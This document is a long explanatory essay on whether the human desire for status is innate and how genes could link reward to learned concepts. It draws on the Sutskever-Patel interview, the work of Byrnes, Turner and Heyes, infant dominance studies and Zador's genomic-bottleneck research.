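# How evolution could build in a desire for status, and why a fixed brain region does not explain it

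## What is puzzling about an inborn wish for status?

People want status, that is, to stand high in the eyes of others. They work for praise, dread embarrassment and notice who outranks whom. If this wish is inborn, human genes must produce it, and it is not obvious how they could.

In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever explained the difficulty by contrasting status with smell. Sutskever is a machine-learning researcher who co-founded OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence. The nose has receptors for the chemicals we smell, and the genes that direct brain growth could also connect those receptors to neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward. An animal with that connection will go after food that smells right.

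The body has no receptor that detects social standing. To notice that a colleague thinks less of you than they did yesterday, you have to recognise a face, follow a remark, catch its tone and remember what happened the day before, using concepts such as "colleague" that you learned after birth. This computation involves a large part of the brain. Sutskever could imagine genes tying reward to a receptor, but he found it much harder to imagine them tying reward to the outcome of a computation like this one.

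### How the exchange went

Patel wondered whether the influence very old emotions still have on modern behaviour is an example of successful alignment, which in AI means getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend. In his picture, the brainstem, the stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord, carries a crude directive, roughly "mate with somebody successful". The cortex, the folded outer sheet that does most of the sophisticated thinking, supplies the current meaning of "successful". The directive works even though nothing in the brainstem represents what counts as success today.

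Sutskever replied that the mystery was more general. He felt strongly that the wish to be in good standing, along with our other social desires, is "baked in". He thought it had evolved "pretty recently", so the genetic change behind it cannot have taken long. He also thought it very reliable, since even people with unusual mental conditions and emotional problems tend to have it. He offered these as impressions, without data or dates. Patel added that a desire acquired during life would be less surprising, because an intelligent brain would have acquired it. The genome is not intelligent, and it is unclear how one would even define the feature it has to pick out.

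Sutskever then offered a guess, which he warned was probably false. He said that the cortex is uniform and that its neurons connect mostly to near neighbours. Neurons that share a job, such as processing speech, therefore have to sit together, which is why the cortex has regions. These regions are in mostly the same place from one person to the next. Genes cannot contain the concept of good standing, but they might be able to single out a place. The fixed-location hypothesis is that perhaps evolution hard-coded something like "GPS coordinates" in the cortex, and people care about whatever makes the neurons at those coordinates fire.

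The idea is attractive because the genes don't have to encode a description of status. Ordinary development brings the representation of status to the marked spot, which is already linked to reward. But the idea depends on the representation's location. If someone's representation of status ended up elsewhere, the person should lose the wish for status or start to crave whatever was represented at the marked spot instead.

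Patel objected that in people born blind, another sense takes over the part of the cortex that would have handled sight. He said he would be surprised if those people lost the desires that usually draw on visual cues, such as the wish for the people around them to like them, but he did not claim to know ("I have no idea"). His example bears only indirectly on the hypothesis, because Sutskever had not placed the marked spot in the visual cortex. It still raises the possibility that a patch of cortex can change its function, in which case its location would be a poor way to identify a concept.

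Sutskever agreed and thought he had a stronger objection. In a hemispherectomy, surgeons remove or disconnect one half of a patient's brain, usually to stop severe epilepsy. Sutskever said that children who have had this operation still have all their brain regions, which have somehow moved into the remaining half. If he is right, the location of a region is not fixed and the theory fails. "It would have been cool if it was true," he said, and he left the mystery unresolved. He was speaking from general knowledge, and the strength of his objection depends largely on which regions really move after the surgery and which already had a counterpart in the other half.

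Earlier in the same interview, Sutskever had called emotions relatively simple, perhaps simple enough for someone to map out. He thought most of them came from our mammal ancestors, with a little fine-tuning in hominids (humans and their extinct relatives), and that even the social ones were "not very sophisticated". This is compatible with his later talk of the "sophisticated social things" that people care about, because shame, for example, may well be a simple reaction to complex social events. How such events come to trigger the reaction lacks an explanation.

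### The brain parts and the vocabulary of reward

Following the exchange requires some anatomy. *The Brain and Nervous System*, a university textbook chapter, groups the cortex with several structures beneath it, including the amygdala and the basal ganglia. The amygdala is a small cluster of neurons deep in each temporal lobe, the part of the hemisphere behind the temple, and it has a large role in learned fear. The basal ganglia surround the thalamus, a relay station near the centre of the brain. According to *Brain Basics*, a guide from the US neurological institute NINDS, they initiate and integrate movement. Their largest part, the striatum, also receives a lot of dopamine and is heavily involved in learning which actions bring rewards.

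The hypothalamus and the brainstem are lower down. The hypothalamus regulates hunger, thirst, body temperature and hormone release. It takes up about 4 cubic centimetres, or 0.3 per cent of an adult brain, according to a review of Gareth Leng's *The Heart of the Brain* on the forum LessWrong. The brainstem keeps breathing and heartbeat going. Its upper end, the midbrain, contains many of the brain's dopamine neurons and the superior colliculus, a visual structure separate from the visual cortex.

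Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research and used to work on neuroscience at Google DeepMind, describes the colliculus in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* as mostly innate and quick to detect motion, faces and threats. Sutskever's remark that social matters have no sensor therefore needs a small qualification, because the brain may well have an inborn detector for faces. But detecting a face is not enough to detect one's social standing, since the same person can be an admirer one week and a critic the next.

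A reward signal is activity in the brain, or a number in a learning program, that makes whatever led to it more likely to happen again. Sutskever described the version now common in AI. A program attempts a problem, taking perhaps thousands of steps, and receives a grade for its solution. The grade then adjusts every step. Learning is slow if the program must wait for the final grade, so it can also learn a value function, a running estimate of how well things are going. In Sutskever's chess example, a player who loses a piece knows immediately that something went wrong, without finishing the game.

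In the standard textbook form, learning runs on the gap between what the program expected and what it got:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward that arrives now, V(s) is the value the program had assigned to its previous situation, and V(s′) is the value of the situation it has now reached. The factor γ, slightly below one, makes distant rewards count for less. When δ is positive, things went better than expected, and the program raises its estimate and becomes more likely to act the same way again. Marblestone notes in Asterisk that some dopamine neurons respond in a way that closely parallels δ. This is a good part of why people apply the vocabulary to brains.

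In the formula, a wish can come from the reward r or from the value function V. People learn to want money because it leads to food and comfort, so its attraction comes from V, which is filled in by experience. The pleasure of a sweet taste comes from r. An innate drive also comes from r, because genes specify its reward signal and nobody has to learn it. Patel said he did not know whether to call the brainstem's directive a value function or a reward function. The distinction matters for status because a wish for status that came only from V would not be an innate drive.

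A world model is the body of concepts and expectations that a brain or an AI system learns from experience. Marblestone compares the newborn cortex to an untrained neural network, which could learn to drive a car or produce language but can't do either yet. On that view, a newborn has no neurons that represent "scientist" or "respect". Such neurons emerge later, and the hard-wired parts of the brain contain no record of where they will be.

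### Prestige and dominance

Status can rest on admiration or on fear. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* describes this distinction, which comes from Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White. Dominance is influence that a person gains by threatening to use violence or withhold resources. Prestige is influence that others freely grant to someone with unusual skill or knowledge, because deference gives them the chance to stay close and learn. The same study found both kinds of hierarchy in real groups, but neither was related to knowledge of the task at hand, which fits a little poorly with the idea that people defer to expertise.

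The distinction itself seems well supported. *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression* reports that researchers have found it in North America and in small traditional communities around the world, but also cites some opposing work.

Sutskever's phrases, being "seen positively" and being "in good standing", describe something close to prestige, which differs from dominance because a bully can have high rank without anyone seeing him positively. They may also describe something more modest than prestige, since a person can want to be liked without wanting to outrank anyone. The difference between prestige and dominance affects his claim that the desire arose "pretty recently". Dominance is common across social species, so the wish for it could be very old. Henrich and Gil-White argued that prestige is unique to humans, because humans depend so heavily on learning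 from one another. If they are right, "pretty recently" is a fair description of the wish for prestige but not of the wish for dominance. A short history would also favour explanations in which a small genetic change puts older machinery to a new use, over ones that need a long list of new instructions.

### Three questions in one

Sutskever and Patel moved quickly between three questions: whether the wish for status is inborn, where the brain represents status, and how the wish gets attached to ideas a person has learned. Answering one settles less about the others than the conversation suggests.

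Sutskever's main evidence that the wish for status is inborn was how reliably people develop it, but reliability alone is weak evidence. Nearly everyone comes to expect dropped objects to fall, and they could all have learned this, because objects fall everywhere. Other people's good opinion brings help, company and protection in every society, so a child with no innate drive for status might still learn to want it, much as adults learn to want money.

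The location of a brain region does not show whether its content is inborn. Speech regions sit in roughly the same place in most people, as Sutskever said, but no one is born knowing any words, so a fixed place is compatible with fully learned content. An inborn wish is also compatible with a representation that ends up in different places in different people, provided that genes have some way of targeting it that doesn't depend on location. Nor does anyone have a good map of where the brain represents status. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a review of the neuroscience of status, warns that almost no human brain-imaging experiment separates freely given deference from rank in general, so what these studies have located is probably not prestige in particular.

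Sutskever found it mysterious how an inborn wish for status could become attached to learned ideas. The fixed-location hypothesis explains the attachment by where those ideas are located in the brain, so blindness and brain surgery count as evidence against the hypothesis but not against the wish being inborn. If the hypothesis is wrong, the wish may still be innate, as Sutskever believed, but its attachment to learned ideas will need another explanation. If the wish is learned, most of the puzzle goes away, because values that come from experience routinely become attached to learned concepts.

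Sutskever had said that he knew of no good hypothesis. Five weeks later, on 30 December 2025, Marblestone replied that there was one. In Patel's *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, he credited it to Steven Byrnes, a former physicist who works on AI safety, and said that Byrnes essentially "has an answer to Ilya's question". Marblestone used himself as an example of what the answer has to explain. If he garbled a theory of the AI researcher Yann LeCun on the podcast and imagined LeCun listening, he would feel ashamed and want to hide, although LeCun and podcasts played no part in human evolution. Byrnes proposes a way that an inborn reaction could, through learning, come to respond to such ideas without needing a fixed location in the cortex. Marblestone admitted to being "recently obsessed" with Byrnes's theories, but he called the work "very speculative" on the podcast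 and "far from validated in its details" in Asterisk.

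## Is the wish for status inborn?

Byrnes's answer and the fixed-location hypothesis are needed only if genes supply part of the wish for status. Sutskever assumed they do because nearly everyone seems to have the wish. Psychologists who have studied the question disagree about both the facts and what they could prove.

### What would count as evidence?

People who call a trait inborn usually argue that everyone has it, that it appears early in life, that people act on it even when they gain nothing, that relatives resemble one another in it, or that other animals share it. Most of this could also be true of a trait that every child learns.

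In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2023) offers a way to tell inborn traits from learned ones. She starts from Noam Chomsky's "poverty of the stimulus" argument about language. If children can do something before their surroundings have given them enough information to learn it, the information probably came from their genes. Heyes adds that where the surroundings are rich in the relevant information, learning remains a good explanation, however early or widespread the trait is. Her article is about norms, the rules a group has for what people may and must do, but the test works just as well for status.

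By this test, the universality of the wish for status is weak evidence that it is inborn, as weak as the reliability that impressed Sutskever. Heyes points out that societies with similar problems and the same general learning abilities may arrive at roughly the same solutions. Early onset is better evidence, but only if the wish appears before a child has had much chance to learn it, and babies start learning about the people who feed them very early.

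People sometimes seek esteem even when they gain nothing else from it. This seems to be stronger evidence that the wish is inborn, since someone who wants esteem only for what it brings should lose interest when it brings nothing. But the wish could still be learned, because learned wants often outlast the reasons for them. A miser, for example, once learned that money is useful and now hoards more than he could ever spend.

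Twin studies can show whether genetic differences help explain why some people want status more than others, but not whether the wish has its own inborn reward signal. Genes that make a child tall, talkative or sensitive to criticism would change what the child learns about status, so the wish would run in families even if no gene specified it. The wish could also be inborn even if genetic differences explained little of the variation in it. Genes build five fingers on each hand, but accidents cause most of the variation in how many fingers adults have.

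Status-seeking in another species suggests that something behind it evolved long ago, but that may not be the wish for status itself. Rats, monkeys and people all learn from reward, and a young chimpanzee, like a child, grows up among others whose goodwill matters to it, so it may learn to want status.

### How much adults care

In *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) make the fullest case for status as a basic motive, reviewing research from psychology, economics, sociology and public health. They define status as respect, admiration and voluntary deference, which makes it the same as prestige. They exclude dominance, remarking that few scholars, if any, have proposed a basic human need to gain influence through fear.

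They called a motive fundamental if it met four criteria. Satisfying it must affect long-term well-being and health, it must drive many kinds of behaviour, it must not derive from another motive, and it must appear across cultures, ages, sexes and personalities. They drew nine predictions from these criteria and concluded that the evidence supported treating the desire for status as fundamental.

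People whose standing among friends, colleagues and neighbours was one standard deviation higher reported well-being that was, on average, a little under half a standard deviation higher (a standardised coefficient of 0.45). Business students who gained status when they moved from school to work became happier, and those who lost it became less happy. In a survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, feeling respected predicted long-term positive and negative feelings better than any other need in the study, though the measure of respect also asked whether people felt proud of something, which is not quite the same. A meta-analysis of 208 studies found that the stress hormone cortisol rose more than three times as much when other people might judge a person's performance as when nobody would.

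Cheerful people may win more respect, so the correlations alone don't show that respect makes people cheerful. In experiments, Mark Leary and colleagues gave volunteers false reports of how many group members had nominated them as leader and how many wanted them in the group at all. Both reports changed the volunteers' self-esteem, and the leadership votes still had an effect after the researchers accounted for how accepted people felt. People also protect their standing by not asking for help, even though asking can make others like them more. Anderson and colleagues reasonably concluded that the wish for status is more than a wish to belong.

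However, belonging was the only rival motive they examined closely. They did not rule out that people learn to want esteem because it brings influence, help and scarce goods. They gave this as a second reason to expect their hypothesis to hold. Evolution aside, they argued, the rewards that societies give to respected people would probably create a strong and widespread wish for respect. A learned motive could therefore meet all four criteria, so "fundamental" in their sense does not mean inborn.

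One study in their review comes closest to testing whether people want status for its own sake. Volunteers in five countries gave up money to receive applause, which has no cash value, so they seem to have wanted status without gain. But the volunteers were adults who had spent their lives in places where applause and good fortune tend to go together. The amount they gave up also varied by country, which suggests that culture sets at least the strength of the wish.

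The review moderately supports Sutskever's claim of reliability. In one laboratory study, 88 per cent of participants wanted the highest or second-highest rank in their group. When people described real groups they belonged to, only 55 per cent wanted to be at or near the top. Further experiments suggested that people settled for a lower rank when they thought the group expected it of them. The authors called cross-cultural research on status "scant" and listed genetic differences in the strength of the wish among the questions still to study.

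### What infants expect and toddlers prefer

Infants ought to be more informative than adults about what is inborn, because adults have had decades to learn. *Preverbal infants mentally represent social dominance*, published by Lotte Thomsen and colleagues in 2011, reports five studies with 144 infants, according to the abstract reprinted by Bownds (2011). A large figure and a small one each tried to reach the opposite side of a platform, and one had to give way, as described in *Children and Adults Use Physical Size and Numerical Alliances in Third-Party Judgments*. Infants tend to look longer at events that surprise them. According to a European Commission summary, they watched for an average of 12 seconds when the small figure yielded and 20 seconds when the large one did. Infants of 10 to 13 months showed this difference, but infants of 8 months did not.

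Later experiments found subtler expectations. In *Representation of stable social dominance relations by human infants*, Mascaro and Csibra (2012) found that 15-month-olds, and to a lesser extent 12-month-olds, expected dominance between two individuals to be stable. In *Infants infer third-party social dominance relationships*, infants aged 9 to 12 months expected an individual to win a conflict that only its allies could see. When neither side's allies could see the conflict, the infants did not expect the individual from the larger group to win.

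In *Dominance in Humans*, a review of dominance across the lifespan, Zeng, Cheng and Henrich (2022) argue that abilities that appear so early and reliably probably share a genetic basis with those of other primates. They may be right, but Heyes's test leaves the question open. A ten-month-old has spent its whole life being picked up and moved by larger people, and may often have lost toys to an older sibling. The change between 8 and 10 months could come from a maturing brain or from two more months of watching. Comparing infants with and without older siblings might help to separate these two explanations.

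Even if the expectation is inborn, a child can expect someone to win without wishing to be the winner. Experiments on preference come somewhat closer to motivation, and UC Irvine's *Babies prefer those who defer in conflicts, toddlers pick winners* (2019) describes a set led by Ashley Thomas. Toddlers of 21 to 31 months watched two puppets in conflict and then reached for one of them. When one puppet gave way, 20 of 23 toddlers chose the winner, but when the winner knocked the other puppet aside, 18 of 22 chose the loser. Younger infants had preferred the puppet that yielded, and the preference seemed to switch between 16 and 21 months.

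The groups were small, but chance would rarely produce splits this lopsided. The results are hard to reconcile with a simple inborn liking for winners, because the preference reverses with age and also when the winner uses force. However, an inborn preference could mature late. Thomas told MEL Magazine that two years is "fairly old" in developmental psychology, and that bonobos in a separate study had favoured those who won by force. Her colleague Barbara Sarnecka thought the toddlers' dislike of force reflected well on their homes, which would make the preference at least partly learned.

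These toddlers were choosing whom to approach, which does not show that they wanted to be admired themselves. Evidence about children's own rank comes from watching them play. Zeng and colleagues cite dozens of studies in which groups of children as young as two formed linear hierarchies, meaning that if Anna beats Ben and Ben beats Carl, Anna also beats Carl. A few very aggressive children maintained these hierarchies. Physical aggression peaks between ages two and three and declines from about four or five, while prestige becomes more important from middle childhood.

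In a study of German children aged 8 to 11, pairs played with one attractive new toy. Some children got more time with it by helping and giving advice, and others did equally well by shoving, grabbing and hurling insults. The children visibly wanted the toy, and rank may have been only a way to get it. Children also take years to understand prestige. In Britain and China, five-year-olds sometimes confused it with dominance, while ten-year-olds almost never did. That leaves children plenty of time to learn how admiration is useful.

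### Is the desire recent?

The desire for dominance is almost certainly old, although Sutskever thought our social desires had evolved "pretty recently". Biologists have studied pecking orders in chickens since the 1920s, and chimpanzees and bonobos, our closest living relatives, also have ranks. In both species, high rank brings food and mating opportunities, and subordinates acknowledge their place with signals such as pant-grunts. Zeng and colleagues argue that humans probably inherited some psychology of dominance from an ancestor shared with these apes.

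Game theory explains why ranks are so common. In the Hawk-Dove game, two animals meet over food worth V. Doves share it peacefully and get V/2 each. A Hawk takes all of it from a Dove. Two Hawks fight, and the loser suffers an injury costing C, so each Hawk gets (V − C)/2 on average. If C is greater than V and a fraction p of the population are Hawks, the two strategies do equally well when

p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V = (1 − p)V/2

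which gives p = V/C. With food worth 2 and injuries costing 10, a fifth of the animals will be Hawks, and the average animal gets 0.8 from each meeting. Now suppose that animals fight only if they reached the food first, and otherwise back off. They never fight one another, and they average 1. Almost any agreed sign of who should yield can do this job, including size, age or the result of the last fight. When pairs of animals keep to such signs, the group can end up with a stable rank order.

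But the model doesn't require an animal to want rank. A hen that wants grain and remembers who pecked her will help produce a pecking order. Heyes mentions in passing a better clue to an inborn motive. Laboratory rats, mice and hamsters will work for a chance to fight, and they come to prefer places where they have fought before. So at least some aggression is rewarding in itself, although this doesn't show that the animals enjoy having high rank.

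Prestige has a different history. Henrich and Gil-White argued in *The evolution of prestige* (2001) that natural selection first favoured people who copied the most successful individuals, and then people who deferred to them in order to learn from them. This directly explains why people admire others, but the wish to be admired needs a further explanation. Once admirers give deference and favours, everyone has a reason to want admiration, and either natural selection or ordinary learning could produce that wish.

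Parts of prestige may not be unique to humans. Heyes accepts evidence that chimpanzees, too, are more inclined to copy high-status individuals. She suggests that simple attention could explain this in chimpanzees and in children up to about five, because important individuals are bigger, louder and more often watched by others. The exchange of deference for lessons still looks distinctively human, so that part may have arisen "pretty recently".

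Dominance and prestige may both have affected how many descendants people left. Zeng and colleagues reanalysed 46 studies from 33 non-industrial societies and found that men had more surviving children if they were physically formidable (an effect of 0.18, on a scale close to a correlation) or successful hunters (0.30). They treated strength as a sign of dominance and hunting success as a sign of prestige. These are rough measures, since a good hunter can also feed his children better. Joey Cheng's studies of face-to-face groups measured dominance and prestige more directly, by asking people about each other. Both brought influence, and in her 2013 study the correlation between them was only 0.01. Since people can have either without the other, it makes sense to ask separately how the wish for each arose.

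Human evolution might also have made people unusually concerned with others' opinions. In many hunter-gatherer societies, the community punishes bullies with criticism, then ridicule, and eventually exile or death. If our ancestors lived like this, there would have been strong selection pressure in favour of people who minded being disliked. But every child in such a society would also have had ample opportunity to learn to mind being disliked, so the concern may not be inborn.

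### The case for learning

Babies depend on other people for everything. A pleased carer tends to provide food, warmth and a gentle voice, while an angry one may shout. A baby with no inborn interest in anyone's opinion would still learn that other people's moods predict its comfort.

This explains why a child would want approval as a means to something else, but not why an adult wants it for its own sake. Heyes's account of norms adds the missing step, which is conditioned reinforcement. Psychologists have long known that an event that regularly accompanies a reward can become rewarding itself. Heyes's example is a Victorian child who learns to stand when an adult enters the room. At first the child stands because smiles and attention follow. After many repetitions, standing feels good in that setting, and the child no longer does it for the smiles.

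The same process could make approval itself rewarding. In the learning formula, approval would acquire a high value V without needing a reward r of its own. An adult would then enjoy applause even from people he will never meet again, so a desire for status that persists when status brings no gain could still be learned.

A learned wish for status could last even though conditioned rewards usually fade when the original rewards stop coming. In ordinary life, approval never goes long without leading to other rewards, and occasional rewards are enough to maintain many learned habits. The decisive experiment would be to raise a child for whom approval predicted no other rewards, which would be unethical.

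Some of the evidence from adults fits fairly well with the idea that the desire for status is learned. Hunger subsides after a meal, but people who gain status often seem to want it more. In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned volunteers to roles in a negotiation, and those given a high-status role cared more than the others about their opponent's respect. In this respect, the desire for status is more like the desire for money, which people learn to want, than like hunger. However, an innate drive need not subside when it is satisfied.

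Heyes goes much further than the claim that children learn which behaviours win approval. She contrasts "Big Special" inborn mechanisms, which are complex, uniquely human and dedicated to one task, with "Small Ordinary" changes to abilities that other animals already have. In her view, genes gave humans better general learning and memory, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and greater sensitivity to social rewards, while culture supplied most of the rest. She cites a study in which people used the same dopamine mechanisms to learn what a group preferred and to learn which of two boxes earned points. She thinks people learn even emotions such as guilt and shame from others. If so, Marblestone's shame at the thought of LeCun listening would come largely from his upbringing.

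Her article is about norms, but extending its argument to status seems fair. However, the role she concedes to genes matters more for status than for norms. If genes make a smile or a kind voice more rewarding than experience alone would, they specify a reward signal, and the wish for such things is an innate drive, though not a drive for status. So on this reading, even the strongest case for learning leaves something social in the inborn part of the brain.

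### At what level could the wish be inborn?

Byrnes takes a position between these views in *Social status part 2/2*, an essay on everyday social behaviour. When two people want different things, such as pizza and sushi, he describes the one who tends to get their way as "mostly leading". Everyone has an ordinary reason to want to lead, because leading lets them satisfy their other desires. Byrnes asks whether there is also an innate drive to lead.

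He compares this with the way people avoid falling off cliffs. They know that a fall would hurt, and they also have an inborn fear of heights. Both keep people away from the edge, but either can work without the other. People avoid playing with loaded guns because they have learned that guns are dangerous, while many avoid large spiders because of an inborn reaction, even when they know the spiders are harmless.

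Byrnes strongly believes that innate drives play some part in leading, but he doubts that one of them is a drive to lead. He proposes two others, which he loosely describes as a drive to feel liked or admired and a drive to feel feared, each much stronger in some people than in others. Someone who satisfies either will usually find it easier to lead. The two drives correspond quite closely to prestige and dominance, which could therefore have separate evolutionary histories.

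Byrnes objects more broadly that evolutionary psychologists, including Henrich, often describe complicated behaviours, such as imitating successful people, as evolved. He thinks such descriptions are "at the wrong level" to be plausible as neuroscience. He thinks imitating successful people comes partly from a much more general and ancient mechanism, supplemented by small adaptations such as a brainstem reflex to look at faces. This view is very close to Heyes's idea of "Small Ordinary" changes.

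The remaining disagreement is about feeling admired. This is simpler than leading a group, but it is not a sensation like the sight of a smile, since a person can feel admired while reading a letter alone. If Byrnes is right, genes make that feeling rewarding, though he acknowledges that he has yet to work out what the drive is and how it operates. Heyes's account would suggest that the letter pleases because approval has gone together with smiles, attention and help since infancy. The two views should differ most for people who received plenty of affection as children but very little reward for impressing anyone. As adults, these people should care noticeably less about admiration if learning explains the wish, but many of them should still want it if Byrnes's drive exists.

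## Why can't genes simply name the thing to be wanted?

If Byrnes is right that people have an inborn drive to feel admired, the simplest way for genes to produce it would be to build a circuit that fires whenever a person thinks "these people admire me" and then releases a reward. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that genes almost certainly cannot build such a circuit. The thought is made of learned concepts, and a person's genes are set long before learning determines which neurons will represent those concepts.

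### Turner's argument

Turner came to the problem through AI. Programmers who want a system to value trees might try to write code that rewards it according to how many trees it believes there are. That code would have to find the system's concept of a tree, which the system learns only during training. The programmers have to write the code before training, when the network contains only random numbers, so they don't know which parts of it will come to represent trees, or in what form.

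Turner thought the human genome faces the same difficulty. His main example was the fear of death, and his argument goes roughly like this:

1. People learn the concept of death during their lives.
2. They learn it mostly in the cortex, whose fine wiring probably starts out random.
3. The neurons that come to represent death therefore differ from person to person, and so does the pattern in which they fire. Even the broad area that processes language varies somewhat.
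4. An inborn circuit can only take its input from places that genes can specify in advance.
5. So genes cannot build a circuit that fires when someone thinks about death, stays quiet otherwise, and causes fear.

He applied the same reasoning to many other thoughts, including thoughts about one's family, the suspicion that something is a scam, and the judgement that somebody has higher status than oneself.

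The argument doesn't apply to the senses, whose neurons are in predictable places. As in Sutskever's example of smell, genes could connect the eye's output neurons to a detector for cute faces, and connect that detector to reward. Turner concluded that the inborn machinery is fairly simple and that people's more abstract values develop from it through learning.

People may still fear death. Quintin Pope, who worked on these ideas with Turner, pointed out that death is obviously bad by the standards of nearly everything else a person wants. Someone who hopes to see her children grow up has a reason to stay alive, whether or not she has an inborn fear of dying.

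Turner first put his confidence that genes have direct access to several interesting kinds of thought at 4 per cent. He raised it to 8 per cent after a conversation with a colleague and later cut it to 3 per cent, partly because of a 1950s critique by the psychologist Daniel Lehrman. Konrad Lorenz had called the pecking of newly hatched chicks innate, but Lehrman cited research that traced it to movements the chick makes inside the egg. This example is a good reason to be careful with the word "innate", but it is only weak evidence about human thoughts.

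### What is the symbol grounding problem?

Byrnes had already called this obstacle a "symbol grounding problem". The phrase comes from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who used it slightly differently.

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) considered programs that manipulate symbols using rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes. Such a program runs the same way whatever its symbols mean, and the people who use it supply the meaning. Harnad asked how the symbols could have meaning for the program itself. He compared the task to learning Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more characters you can't read. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that he aimed this criticism at symbolic AI, not at neural networks.

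Harnad's solution was to connect the basic symbols to detectors that pick out things such as horses from sensory input. He wrote that some of these detectors might be innate, but that people must learn most of them because "evolution could hardly anticipate all of the categories we may ever need".

In Byrnes's *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised in 2025), the concepts already have meaning in Harnad's sense, because the brain formed them from patterns in what it saw and heard, but they lack a connection to inborn reactions. Byrnes imagines that an acquaintance, Rita, makes a remark about politics that implies she thinks he is stupid. Some pattern of activity in his cortex represents Rita and her remark. If he has an inborn drive to feel admired, that pattern has to affect a hard-wired circuit in his hypothalamus or brainstem.

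Byrnes rejects two quick answers. The first is that genes wire those particular neurons to the circuit, which only restates the problem because it doesn't explain how genes could pick them out. The second is that the brain learns the connection. This may be true, but learning needs a signal that shows when a guess was right or wrong, and this answer doesn't explain where that signal comes from. Byrnes's own answer relies on learned predictors, which are circuits that learn to forecast inborn reactions. He admits that there may be no solution, in which case his theory that the cortex learns its content from scratch would be wrong.

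In Asterisk, Marblestone treats Byrnes's puzzle as a version of Harnad's. The two puzzles are related, but solving one would not solve the other. A robot could understand that Rita had insulted it and still have no reaction.

### How much can a genome hold?

People often support Turner's conclusion by pointing out how small the genome is. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each is one of four kinds, which takes two bits to record:

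3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits, or about 0.75 gigabytes

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compared the capacity of the genome with the wiring of the brain. Anthony Zador is a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with more than a thousand connections each, or roughly 10¹⁴ connections (synapses) in all. To record where one connection goes, you have to pick one neuron out of 10¹¹, which takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. The full list would need

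10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460,000 gigabytes

This is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if the genome held nothing else. Zador rounds the shortfall to at least a factor of a million.

Tiny animals don't have this problem. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table of every possible connection between them would take about 90,000 bits. Its genome can hold about 200 million bits, according to Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*). Worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring.

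Human genes can't list the brain's connections or contain a separate entry for everything a person likes. Byrnes gives the examples of a brand of chocolate, the Charles River and his neighbour Dani, and says he could add 5,000 more. He guesses that describing our inborn reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions.

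The genome has enough room to specify the neurons for one concept, such as status. Specifying one neuron takes 37 bits, so specifying a thousand takes 37,000, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of the genome. But the neurons that represent status differ from person to person and depend on what each person learns after birth, so genes can't specify them in advance.

For the same reason, a larger genome would not help. Zador notes that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours. A human genome that large still could not specify where a particular child will store the concept "colleague".

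### The genomic bottleneck

Zador drew a different lesson from the genome's small size. He thinks most animal behaviour is innate, and that the genome must therefore store it in compressed form, as rules for wiring a brain. He calls this compression the "genomic bottleneck". A rule such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" is short, but it can wire a grid of any size.

Some innate behaviour is elaborate. Two closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ in the length and complexity of their tunnels. When mothers of one species raise pups of the other, the pups still dig like their biological parents.

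In 2024 Zador, Sergey Shuvaev, Divyansha Lachi and Alexei Koulakov used artificial neural networks to test how far such compression could go. A large network performed a task, and a much smaller one represented the genome. Each neuron in the large network had a short label of ones and zeros, loosely modelled on the molecules that mark a cell's surface. The small network took the labels of two neurons and calculated how strongly to connect them.

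The researchers trained the large network for a while and then trained the small one to reproduce its connections. They used the small network to generate a new large network, and repeated the cycle. They were looking for a genome G that made this quantity small:

J = E₀(G) + γH(G)

Here E₀ is the large network's error before any training of its own, H is the size of the genome, and γ sets how much that size counts. In practice they chose a genome size and then reduced the error as far as they could.

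| Task | Compression | Performance before training | Performance of an ordinary network after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Sorting small photographs into ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Playing the video game BeamRider | about 3,500-fold | close to the trained level | – |
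| Making a simulated cheetah run | 4.9-fold | close to the trained level | – |

Guessing would get 10 per cent of the digits and photographs right. Fewer than 2,000 numbers generated the 636,010 numbers in a digit-reading network, a 322-fold compression. When the researchers shuffled the generated connections, the network did no better than chance, so its success must have come from how the connections were arranged.

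Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure isn't biologically realistic. It copies what each large network has learned back into the genome, whereas animals do not pass on what they learn in their DNA. The compression is also far short of 600,000-fold. A genome for reading digits did not help with recognising clothes, and slightly slowed the learning.

Still, the simulations show that a small genome can build a detector for a complicated pattern if the pattern stays the same from one generation to the next. This refutes a hasty version of Turner's argument, that a small genome allows hardly any innate knowledge. But the digit-reading network didn't face the problem Turner described. The researchers decided before training which output neuron would stand for "seven", so its location was already known. If genes build a detector themselves, they can also connect it to reward. Turner's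 argument therefore depends on how much of what the cortex represents is learned.

### Does the cortex learn its content from scratch?

Byrnes's *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (revised in January 2026) proposes that more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum, at first helps the animal no more often than chance would, and becomes useful only by learning.

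This view is less extreme than it may sound. Byrnes thinks genes supply the cortex with its learning rules, its large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each area learns. He also thinks the brainstem and hypothalamus contain many innate behaviours. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another that makes them run. Learning from scratch can even produce behaviour we would call innate. A bird might be born able to recognise a good song but unable to sing one, and then practise until it succeeds.

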